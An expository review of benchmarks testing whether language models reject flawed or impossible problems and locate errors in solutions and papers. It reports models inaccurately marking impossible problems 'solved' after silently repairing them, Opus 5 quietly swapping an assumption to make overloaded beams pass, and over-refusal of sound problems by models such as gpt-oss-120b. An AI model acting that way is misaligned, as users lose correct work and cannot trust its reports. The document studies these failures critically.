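*Euston* (2026) points out that a model that always refuses gets a perfect score on a set containing only corrupted statements. A high score on such a set could therefore come from skill or from a habit of objecting, but a low score is evidence of failure, because objecting indiscriminately could only have raised it. In FaultyScience, Qwen2.5-72B's 10.8% without a hint is more informative than its 95.0% on the direct question.

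Suppose one model objects to 90% of faulty questions and 80% of sound ones, and another objects to 60% of faulty questions and 2% of sound ones. The first model would score higher on a test with only faulty questions. But if users ask 1,000 questions and 50 are faulty, the first model makes 45 justified objections and 760 false alarms, while the second makes 30 justified objections and 19 false alarms. Most people would soon stop reading the first model's objections.

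Some real models behave like the first one. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave five small models questions from Reddit, some with false premises. When told to check the premises, one model challenged 74% of the questions with false premises and 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the model that scored 95.0% on FaultyScience, challenged 76% of the questions with false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections didn't help identify false premises. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. When Wagner asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a question's premises were sound, it mostly said yes, with an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises.

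Ahn and colleagues did not test their direct question on sound questions, so it is unclear how much of the 95.0% reflects an ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones. They did run two ordinary benchmarks on a model they had trained to object. It objected to about 13% of 187 questions about causation and to none of 448 hard science questions. This is some reassurance about the trained model, but they did not run the same check on the models in their main comparison.

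*SOOHAK* has a partial safeguard, a rule against refusals that ignore the mathematics. But gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of 30 sound engineering problems in Yang and Wang's test, still scored 43.8% under that rule, slightly above GPT-5. *SOOHAK* would count a wrongly rejected problem among its 340 sound ones as unsolved, like any other mistake. The same is true of the original theorems in *BrokenMath*.

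Adding sound questions makes a result much easier to interpret. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small on-device model with 110 questions that had false premises and 150 sound ones. The model declined to answer 30.9% of the first group and 0.7% of the second. It missed most of the faults, but the questions it declined were usually faulty.

### Why models answer anyway

Ahn and colleagues blame the way language models generate text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They argue that this combines choosing the task, either checking the question or answering it, with writing the answer. Once a reply starts as an answer, the most likely next words continue it, and the model never uses its ability to recognize the fault. Asking directly whether the question is valid sets the task before the reply begins.

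This may describe what happens inside a reply, but it doesn't explain why models differ so much. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both generate text token by token, yet one rejected 71.7% of the false statements in BrokenArXiv and the other rejected 4.5%. Yang and Wang gave three recent models impossible engineering problems without any warning, although the status they required hinted that "cannot solve" was possible. Of the 90 replies, 78 rejected the problem, so token-by-token generation evidently doesn't prevent a model from objecting.

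Sathyanathan and colleagues found small gains from having models reason before they answer. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on code, and both the highest unprompted score (57%, DeepSeek-R1) and the lowest (12%, o4-mini) came from reasoning models. If the trouble were committing to an answer too early, reasoning first should help much more, because it gives models time to check before they reply.

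Ahn and colleagues' remedy also counts against the strong form of their explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-72B to begin each reply with a marker for either checking or answering, using its own earlier replies to the direct and plain prompts as examples. Its unprompted score rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. The trained model still writes one token at a time, including the marker, so training was enough to change the behaviour. A version trained on GPT-4's replies chose the answering marker but then objected on 25% of the faulty questions, which suggests that a model can abandon its early choice of task. Ahn and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same objections without the marker, so it is unclear how much the marker contributed.

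Their explanation also assumes that the models detect that the questions are faulty. Wagner's results suggest that they may do so less reliably than a score of 95.0% implies. A probe on the models' activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on one standard test set, but a classifier that used only the words of the questions did nearly as well. On the Reddit questions, where the wording offered fewer clues, the probe ranked a false-premise question above a sound one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

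A simpler explanation, which *Euston* supports, is that training rewards models for answering but not for withholding an answer. This fits the mistakes that remained after Ahn and colleagues' training, such as choosing the closest option when every option was wrong, or treating a gear's weight of −2 kilograms as a typo. It also fits the large differences between models with similar mathematical ability, since companies train their models differently.

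The wording of the request also affects scores. "Please answer the following question" implies that an answer exists, and a cooperative person might also correct an obvious slip without mentioning it. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on FaultyScience from 10.8% to 40.1%.

Training that rewards answering seems the most likely main cause, but the evidence here is indirect because none of these studies trained copies of the same model on the same questions while changing only what earned a reward.

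## Tests with matched sound and flawed problems

Sound questions are most useful as a control when they closely resemble the faulty ones. Yang and Wang therefore wrote their engineering problems in pairs. Each pair has a sound version and a flawed copy, with one number or premise changed to make the situation impossible. At the end of September 2026, they gave 30 of these pairs to 14 models without warning them that a problem might be flawed.

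Besides exposing false alarms, the sound version shows whether a model that accepts the flawed twin can do the mechanics at all.

The pairs come from five families, with six pairs in each.

| Problem | Flaw in the twin |
|---|---|
| Steel beam on three supports, loaded and then unloaded | The load is more than the beam can carry |
| Beam on a bed that can push but not pull | A gauge reading contradicts the calculated movement |
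| Curved strip that should snap into a second shape | The strip is too shallow to snap |
| Turbine disk in a spin test | The test speed is above the bursting speed |
| Disk held on a shaft by a tight fit | The test loosens a fit that the problem calls tight |

These flaws are all physical contradictions with correct units, so a high score doesn't show that a model would notice a dimensional error.

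### Proving that a problem is impossible

A wrong answer key could cause a correct rejection to be scored as a false alarm. Yang and Wang wrote two programs for each family, using different numerical methods, and kept a problem only if the programs agreed to one part in a million on every numerical answer. They also dropped problems where another reading of the wording would noticeably change the answer. For three of the five families, they ran a third check with an existing structural simulator, OpenSees, and it reproduced every planted flaw.

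Agreement between programs is good evidence that a calculated state is correct. To call a problem impossible, one also has to know that no other state fits the data. For the beam on a bed, this follows from an energy argument. Let w(x) be the downward deflection of the beam at position x, and let ⟨w⟩ equal w where the beam presses into the bed and zero where it has lifted off. The energy is

Π(w) = ½∫EI(w″)² dx + ½∫k⟨w⟩² dx − ΣPᵢw(xᵢ)

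Here EI is the beam's resistance to bending, k is the stiffness of the bed per unit length, and Pᵢ is the load at position xᵢ. The first integral is the energy stored in the bent beam, the second is the energy stored in the compressed bed, and the sum is the work done by the loads.

The beam is in equilibrium when Π is at its minimum. Because Π is convex (bowl-shaped), any two minima could differ only by a shift or tilt of the whole beam, which doesn't change its bending. But a shift or tilt changes the energy of the bed wherever the beam touches it, and the beam must touch the bed somewhere to hold up the loads. So there is only one equilibrium. In the example from the opening section, the beam's left end is 3.49 millimetres up at equilibrium, so a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres down is impossible under the stated assumptions.

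Two programs can still share an assumption that the problem never states, and their agreement won't reveal it. The cross-section of the beam on three supports changes at the middle support, and both programs use the strength of the weaker section there, as standard theory requires. In a follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Yang and Wang acknowledge that the problem text didn't state this rule explicitly. If the stronger section's strength were used instead, 14 of the follow-up's 20 main overloaded beams could carry their loads.

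### Four replies to one beam

GPT-6-Astra rejected the beam problem with the contradictory gauge, while Fable 5.1 set the gauge aside and reported "solved". Two older models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, also reported "solved". Sonnet 5 wrongly concluded that the reading "directly confirms" that the left end stayed in contact with the bed, and it calculated answers for a beam touching the bed along its whole length. Haiku 4.5 took the 2.84 millimetres as the movement of the end and based its answer on that number without checking it.

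Of the three replies marked "solved", only Fable 5.1's gave numbers for a beam that could exist.

### Solving and rejecting

Yang and Wang also measured how well the models solved 25 separate sound problems from the same five families. The table lists the results of the first run.

| Model | Solved (of 25) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | Sound versions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
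| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Models that solved more problems generally rejected more flawed twins (rank correlation 0.70), but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 problems and rejected 28 flawed twins, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Inability to do the mechanics doesn't explain this gap. On pairs where each model had solved the sound version, GPT-5.5 rejected 16 of 18 flawed twins and Opus 4.8 rejected 5 of 25.

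Two features of the test complicate these comparisons. Yang and Wang chose the families partly because Sonnet 5 had failed trial problems from them, so its low scores partly reflect that choice. In five of the six sound problems about the beam on a bed, the gauge reading is one of the requested answers, which makes those problems easier.

The changed number may also have revealed the flaw. In the follow-up, Yang and Wang reanalysed the original pairs and found that in four families this number alone perfectly separated the flawed problems from the sound ones. In the fifth, the beam on three supports, a flawed problem had the larger load factor in 94% of comparisons with a sound one. A model might therefore have rejected some problems because the load or speed was unusual, without doing the mechanics. I doubt this explains many rejections, though, because in 275 of the 279 rejections by models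 other than gpt-oss-120b, the model named the planted flaw.

### What the models did when they missed a flaw

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed twins. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". Eight of those 11 disregarded the contradictory gauge. In two others, about overloaded beams, Opus 5 replaced the impossible load with the largest one the beam could carry. In the remaining one, Fable 5.1 gave a pressure of zero for a fit described as tight in the problem. The twelfth reply, also from Opus 5, combined the moments at collapse with the impossible load, and its answer did not match any possible state of the beam.

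Eight of the 12 misses involved the gauge, so the result mostly reflects how three models handled one kind of contradiction. It may not hold for contradictions that are harder to repair.

Older models missed flaws for other reasons. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in only 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those 8 it gave numbers for the impossible situation, such as the bend remaining in a beam after a load that would have collapsed it. Sonnet 5 made a relevant check but misread the result on 14 flawed twins. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it on 21 twins.

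GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 made these classifications without being told which model had written each reply. They agreed on 94% of 232 labels, and GPT-6-Astra settled the rest. No human engineer checked the labels, and the two models could have made the same mistakes. The finding about repairs is better supported, because Yang and Wang also compared the returned numbers with the solutions of the corrected problems.

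### The retest and the answer form

Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed twins in its first three runs. In a new run soon afterwards, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang had not changed the prompts, their software or the model name. Opus 5 solved 28 of the 30 sound versions, so it could still do the mechanics. Either Anthropic had changed the model behind the name, or the model varies more from run to run than the first three runs suggested.

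In the first run, Opus 5 looked far better than Opus 4.8, with 23 rejections to 7, but in the new runs the figures were 12 and 9. One run on 30 problems is evidently not enough to show that a newer model is better at rejecting flawed problems.

Alongside the new runs, Yang and Wang tried a different answer form, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and required a defect type from a list and a one-sentence reason. The instructions still didn't tell the models to check the problem. Each cell in the table gives the result with the old form, then the new one.

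| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Sound versions solved | Sound versions rejected | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

Sonnet 5 has fewer pairs because a usage limit ended its run early, and six of its 16 replies to flawed twins under the old form are missing.

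The new form clearly helped three of the models, despite its drawbacks. Sonnet 5.5 already rejected most flawed twins with the old form, and the new form reduced its correct solutions by more than it increased its correct rejections. A user who expects few flawed problems might reasonably keep the old form for such a model, since each lost solution leaves a sound problem unsolved.

Part of the effect may come from the word "flawed", which describes the situation better than "cannot solve" when a model has just solved a repaired version of the problem. But the list of defects is also a hint that defects exist. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its original misses, yet it rejected all 30 flawed twins when given the new form, which suggests that the form led it to check for flaws as well as report them.

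An explicit warning had similar benefits and costs. On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang combined the new form with an instruction to check the problem. Every model that had missed a flaw rejected more of the nine flawed versions, but five models also rejected more of the sound ones. GPT-5.5 had got both versions right in seven of the nine pairs, but only four with the warning.

### Finding a planted error in a solution

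In a separate critique task, Yang and Wang took 21 correct solutions to simpler mechanics problems and made a copy of each with one wrong step. They asked 13 of the models to find the error. In 273 attempts on the flawed copies, the models detected the error in 261 and located it correctly in 259. The only two false alarms on the correct solutions came from GPT-5.5.

Eight models detected all 21 errors. Haiku 4.5 detected the fewest, with 14. gpt-oss-120b detected 20, although it solved only 11 of 52 ordinary problems at this level.

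The same 13 models did much worse when the fault was in the problem statement. Given 20 flawed problems each at the same level, they rejected 143 of 260 (55%) without a warning. When told to check and allowed to answer "flawed", they rejected 239 (92%) but also raised 12 false alarms, eight of them from gpt-oss-120b. Opus 4.8 detected every wrong step in the critique task but, without a warning, rejected only 6 of the 20 flawed problems.

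The critique task is explicitly to look for an error, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The errors may also have been easy to spot. A single wrong step in an otherwise correct solution conflicts with the text around it, whereas a false premise can be consistent with every step that follows. Srivatsa and colleagues found that older models were poor at locating errors in students' solutions, which are rarely correct apart from a single step.

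### Loads a known distance past the limit

A model might accept an overloaded beam because it can't calculate the limit precisely enough. Yang and Wang tested this in their follow-up with turbine disks and beams on three supports, setting each load or speed a known distance above or below the limit. They sampled the numbers so that the load or speed alone gave almost no clue to which designs were flawed. In separate questions, they asked 12 models to calculate the limit.

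Of the three best models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 flawed designs and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. The designs they rejected included some only 0.01% past the limit. None of the three rejected any of the 70 sound designs.

Of 20 overloaded beams, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two, Opus 5 rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none. Rounding in the data could justify accepting loads up to 3% over the limit, but these models also accepted loads 10–30% over it. When they calculated the limit separately, they were typically off by less than 0.02%, so imprecision can't explain why they accepted the larger overloads.

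One problem required Gemini 3.8 Flash to report a beam's load limit as part of its answer. The model correctly calculated that a 4.5-metre span would collapse under 395 kilonewtons, so the beam could carry at most 1.162 times the reference load of 340 kilonewtons. The problem also asked about the beam's state after carrying 1.511 times the reference load, or about 514 kilonewtons. The model gave an answer and reported "solved".

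Yang and Wang then asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 flawed new designs and none of the 40 sound ones. When they asked it for full answers about the same designs, it accepted 21 of the 40 flawed ones. In the yes-or-no version, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 flawed beams and no sound ones.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap but didn't include sound questions as a control. Opus 5 scored perfectly on both flawed and sound designs, so at least here, it could tell them apart when asked directly. That doesn't show it made the same judgement while writing a full answer.

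The original test allowed no tools, whereas a working engineer would use software. In the follow-up, Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 a Python tool and found no detectable change in how often they rejected designs. Opus 5 accepted 28 flawed designs with the tool, and in 22 of those cases its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. Better calculation would not have prevented those 22 errors, because the model already had the correct comparison available and did not act on it.

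Adding a scoring rule to the prompt helped in some cases. Yang and Wang told models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero. With this rule, Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 flawed disk problems to all 18, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18. Neither model rejected a sound disk problem. But Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 beam problems that were sound, after rejecting none without the rule. The results for the two Opus models fit the idea that models answer flawed questions because answering is usually rewarded. However, the rule also mentioned the option to decline, and it changed only the prompt, not the models' training.

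### When repairing the problem is good engineering

An engineer who received the gauge problem from a colleague might well reply as Fable 5.1 did. That reply is more useful than a bare refusal if the colleague reads all of it. Yang and Wang's form did not allow a model to mark a problem "cannot solve" and also give answers.

The same reply is a failure for software that reads only the status. The model mentioned the repair in a field that software could read in six of the 11 repaired replies, and only in the surrounding text in the other five.

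Even an open repair requires guessing which data is wrong. On a real site, the gauge reading might be the most reliable data, and the mistake might be in the recorded loads or in the assumption that nothing holds the end down. Results calculated without the gauge reading would then describe a different beam from the one on the site.

The prompt in *FlowEdit* (2026) requires the model to solve a contradictory problem under every valid interpretation instead of choosing one. This works well for the rectangle with an impossible diagonal, where ignoring each measurement in turn gives three possible areas. It works less well for the beam, where distrusting the gauge gives one set of answers, but trusting it gives none until someone works out which other data are wrong.

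Unstated repairs are harder to defend. In the follow-up, Opus 5 accepted 19 overloaded beams. In ten of those replies, it used the stronger section at the middle support and never stated that the load exceeded the limit. On the sound beams where the choice mattered, it used the weaker section every time, so it changed the assumption only where doing so made an impossible problem solvable. Using the stronger section overstates what the beam can carry, so an engineer who trusted such an answer could overload the beam.

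Yang and Wang then added the weaker-section rule to the problem text and stated that the data were exact. Opus 5 stopped using the stronger section in the beams it accepted, but it still accepted 15 of 20 overloaded beams. Thirteen of those 15 replies described the load as impossible and still reported "solved".

Petrov and colleagues score it as a success when a model silently corrects a theorem, but they write that correcting the user openly is more appropriate. For engineering, I would count a silent repair as a failure, because neither a person nor a program reading the answer can tell that it belongs to a different problem. An open repair fails only when the reader is a program that ignores the explanation.

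Yang and Wang tried a form that could serve both kinds of reader by giving each requested quantity its own status, so that a model could decline one impossible value and keep the rest. On the original beams, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 14 of 20, and in all 14 it withheld only the impossible value and got the other three right. It still accepted 20 of the 40 flawed new designs. They suggest that software could prompt the model with the yes-or-no question before accepting a full answer, but they haven't yet tested how much that would help.

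## Tests with annotated errors in worked solutions

Most models found nearly all the wrong steps that Yang and Wang planted in correct solutions. Errors that arise naturally are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are, so experts have to read each solution and mark the step that goes wrong. Several test sets now consist mostly of solutions marked in this way. Their questions are sound, and any error is in the reasoning.

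### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open-weight models wrote to mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. The model under test reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. It must give the number of the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct.

One problem asks for an integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and rewrites cos 208° as cos(−28°). This is the first wrong step, because the identity lacks a minus sign. The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but leads to the answer n = 28 instead of the correct 152. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because people can reasonably disagree about whether a later step that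 builds on it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues prove that a checker cannot always identify where a solution first breaks if it tests only whether each step follows from the text before it. Two solutions can pass and fail this test at the same steps and still break in different places. The result follows almost directly from their definition of a break, which also includes steps that fail to support the next one.

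For *ProcessBench*, three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics read each solution and could see a reference solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators and kept the solution only if three agreed. This rule excluded about 30% of the solutions, which may have included many of the hardest. The first three annotators all agreed on only about half of the flawed olympiad-level solutions that were kept.

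A grader that checked only final answers would have missed many of the errors. In Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four subsets, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in the grade-school subset.

### A worked score

The *ProcessBench* score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model picks exactly the annotated step, and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. Zheng and colleagues call this F1, although the usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

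On Omni-MATH, OpenAI's o1-mini identified the step containing the error in 74.8% of the 759 flawed solutions and accepted 91.7% of the 241 correct ones. Its score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, was 82.4.

The harmonic mean differs more from the ordinary average when the two accuracies are far apart. On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted every sound solution but picked the right step in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of 15.5 and 100 is 57.8, but the harmonic mean is 26.8, and it would be 0 for a model that accepted every solution.

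Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it doesn't show how many of a critic's objections will be right.

### Scores since 2024

In December 2024, o1-mini had the highest average over the four subsets, 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Those models are now out of date, but newer ones score no higher. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports results for GPT-5 and for FARE-20B, a small open model trained to judge other models' work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three later models with extended reasoning switched on in *LSR-Ben*.

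| Model | *ProcessBench* score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* |
| FARE-20B | 84.4 | *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |

The best of these 2026 scores is 84.4, but this doesn't mean that critics have stopped improving. Scores are hard to compare across papers because they depend heavily on prompts and settings. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 56.7, 59.3 and 65.9 in three papers, so a difference of three or four points between papers is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

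The labels probably also keep scores below 100. When experts disagree about which step is the first wrong one, a model can make a defensible choice and still lose the point. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning off, on their own set of 3,595 solutions in science and logic. It objected to a step before the annotated error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and missed the error in 18.1%. Some of the early objections must be false alarms, but others may point to real faults that the annotators did not mark.

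Models also score lower on science than on mathematics. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4 on *ProcessBench* but 69.2 on Sun and colleagues' physics solutions and 56.5 on their chemistry solutions. A *ProcessBench* score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will check a scientific calculation.

*Hard2Verify* sets the same task with harder mathematics. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad-level problems. Annotating the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours. GPT-5 scored 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, scored 2.5, and the weaker models generally accepted nearly every step. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

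GPT-5 scored 89.5 on the easier task of deciding whether a solution contained any error, about 20 points higher than its score for locating the first error.

### Judging a solution and naming its error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model can identify what the error is. It contains solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, code, law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. Experts either confirmed that each solution was sound or described what was wrong with it. For code, the model judges an argument about whether a program is correct. For law, surgery and Lojban, it judges each sentence separately.

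The judging score is F1, with sound items as the positive class. The naming score is the share of flawed items in which the model describes the same error as the expert. A Claude Sonnet model decides whether the two descriptions match. The table gives the best result of any model on each score. The middle column shows the F1 of a model that accepts everything, calculated from the numbers of sound and flawed items.

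| Domain | Judging (best F1) | F1 for accepting everything | Naming the error (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80.4% |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69.1% |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87.4% |
| Code | 0.97 | 0.51 | 76.8% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.67 | 81.9% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.55 | 86.6% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.81 | 81.9% |

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the figures are out of date. They are also only indirect evidence of a gap between judging and naming. The F1 score depends on both sound and flawed items, while the naming score uses only flawed ones, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful number. In mathematics, the two scores are almost equal.

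Models fail to name some errors correctly because it is ambiguous what the error is. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solutions and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's for 78.5% of the science items and 90.5% of the mathematics items. Without the correct solution, the best models scored about nine points lower in science and three in mathematics.

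Comparing models on the same items gives better evidence of a gap. In science, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging solutions, but worse at naming the errors. It must therefore have rejected more solutions without finding the error the expert had marked. A person who relied on such a critic to explain what to fix could waste time on a sound step and leave the real error in place.

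Errors were hardest to name when an argument reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model named the error in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with 26.4% for the human baseline. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and annotators often overlooked subtle faults when the conclusion was right. The low human score also suggests that experts disagree about the fault in some of these arguments.

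### The right step for the wrong reason

*ProcessBench* scores only the step number a critic gives, so a critic can get full credit for a bad objection. In the cosine problem, the critic might reject the faulty step by wrongly claiming that 180 − 208 is 28, not −28, and still get credit because it picked the annotated step.

Asking the critic for a correction would expose the mistake. If it changed −28 to 28, its answer would be n = 28, which is wrong because cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88. Supplying the missing minus sign would give cos 208° = −cos 28° = cos 152°, so n = 152.

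A critic's written reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution wrongly simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. Qwen3-8B accepted the step and repeated the faulty working without recalculating it.

Zhou and colleagues then added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations at each paragraph break in its critique. With a vector that favoured rejection, the model objected to the step and gave the correct result, x + 59. On one *ProcessBench* subset, this vector reduced missed errors by up to a third, and a vector that favoured acceptance reduced false objections by up to 57%. Reducing one kind of mistake tended to increase the other. Since the paragraph break comes before the model writes anything about the next step, the verdict seems to be partly determined before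 the model states its reasons.

If a test requires a correction, the model has to make it in the faulty step, because a model can also reach the right answer by changing later lines, as Srivatsa and colleagues saw. One safeguard is to insert the corrected step into the solution and rework only the lines after it.

*Critique-RL* (2025) instead tests whether a critique helps a second model reach the right answer. Its training method improved a 7-billion-parameter critic's verdicts by 12.7 points on average over an earlier method, but the second model's accuracy by only 5.1. A critic's verdicts can therefore improve more than the usefulness of its critiques. This test works best when the second model can't solve the problem alone, since otherwise it may succeed despite a bad critique.

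Some errors can't be corrected by supplying a different value. One example is the step that cancels a − b in the false proof that 2 = 1. The critic has to state that a − b is zero and that the conclusion therefore doesn't follow, so a grader has to read the explanation.

### Unit errors and zero divisors

It is hard to tell how many dimensional errors these sets contain. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask the *ProcessBench* annotators to label error types, and competition mathematics deals mostly with pure numbers. Only 207 of the 2,221 flawed solutions in *ProcessBench* come from the grade-school subset, where word problems about money, distances and times are common.

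Test sets that do label errors rarely have a separate category for unit errors. Sun and colleagues use the labels knowledge, factual, computational, logical and other, so a unit error could fall under several. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, groups unit conversion errors with arithmetic and substitution errors. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts errors into four categories, none specific to units or undefined expressions.

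*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 520 problems in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers into eight types of error. Unit or dimensional errors made up less than 2% of the total. Misused concepts were the most common type, at about half of the errors for several models, and mathematical or logical errors typically made up 20–30%.

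The true share of unit errors may be higher, because a separate category for inconsistent notation also covers misused units, and GPT-4o may have classified formulas with the wrong dimensions as conceptual errors. Some of the wrong answers may also be due to faults in the grader or the problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of several physics benchmarks, found that such faults explained some apparent model errors. It also found that recent models had nearly saturated the leading benchmarks, so error rates from 2025 don't describe current models.

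If unit errors are this rare, a critic could miss all of them and lose very few points. Suppose 2% of the flawed solutions in a test contain a unit error, and a critic locates 80% of errors of every type and accepts 90% of sound solutions. Its score is 84.7. If it missed every unit error but still located 80% of the others, its accuracy on flawed solutions would fall to 78.4% and its score to 83.8. That drop of less than one point is far smaller than the nine-point spread in Qwen3-8B's scores.

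A separate score for unit errors would not help much either, because there would be too few of them. About half of the 392 physics solutions in Sun and colleagues' set are flawed, and if 2% of those had unit errors, there would be about four to score.

There isn't even a rough count for singular denominators. *ProcessBench* treats a missing crucial condition as an error, so it may include some solutions that divide by a quantity that could be zero, but no label identifies them. No published benchmark seems to test critics specifically on such divisions or on other undefined expressions. The closest tool is the checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, which flags possible divisions by zero, as well as square roots and logarithms whose inputs might be out of range, but it checks formal problem statements, not a model's ability to find these faults in worked solutions. A good total score on the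 existing sets is therefore very weak evidence that a critic would notice a zero divisor.

Matched pairs of solutions would be a natural way to test this. One solution could divide x² = 3x by x, conclude that x = 3, and so lose the solution x = 0. The other could take the same step in a problem where x is the side of a square, so x cannot be zero. A critic that never flagged a division would miss the error in the first solution, and one that flagged every division by an unknown would wrongly flag the second.

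## Tests on whole scientific papers

A worked solution usually fits on a page, but in a paper, the sentence that rules out a zero divisor may come ten pages before the division. A critic also has to choose which of many equations to examine closely. Researchers test models on whole papers mainly by planting errors in good papers and counting how many a model finds, or by letting a model search published papers and having people check its objections.

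### Planting errors that break a claim

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed the main claims of every paper, then altered the text to undermine each claim without creating an obvious contradiction. The model that wrote an error then judged whether it was too easy, and a fresh copy of that model tried to find it. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that were judged too easy or that the copy found, which left only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. After removing files that didn't compile and keeping at most one error per paper from each model, they had 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators checked a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid.

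One altered paper is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. The conference assigns papers using a score that combines a reviewer's bid with T, a measure of how well the paper's text matches the reviewer. In the original, the score is T/2 without a bid and T with one. In the altered version, a bid adds only 0.1 to T/2. For T = 0.52, the average in one dataset, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version. The paper still reports that colluders get up to 30% of the papers they target, which is doubtful with such a small bonus. A unit check would not catch the change because all the terms in the new formula are pure numbers.

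Five models read the altered PDFs and each returned up to ten suspect passages, most serious first. A passage counted as a hit if it matched the altered text or another passage affected by the error, such as the 30% claim. Two passages matched if a language model judged that they did or if their similarity score was above 0.5. To compute that score, a program counts the words it must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other, divides by the length of the longer passage, and subtracts the result from 1. In 253 cases where two human annotators agreed on whether a model had found the error, the automatic verdict matched theirs 246 times.

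The table shows the share of the 713 errors that each model found within its first 1, 3, 6 or 10 passages.

| Model | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
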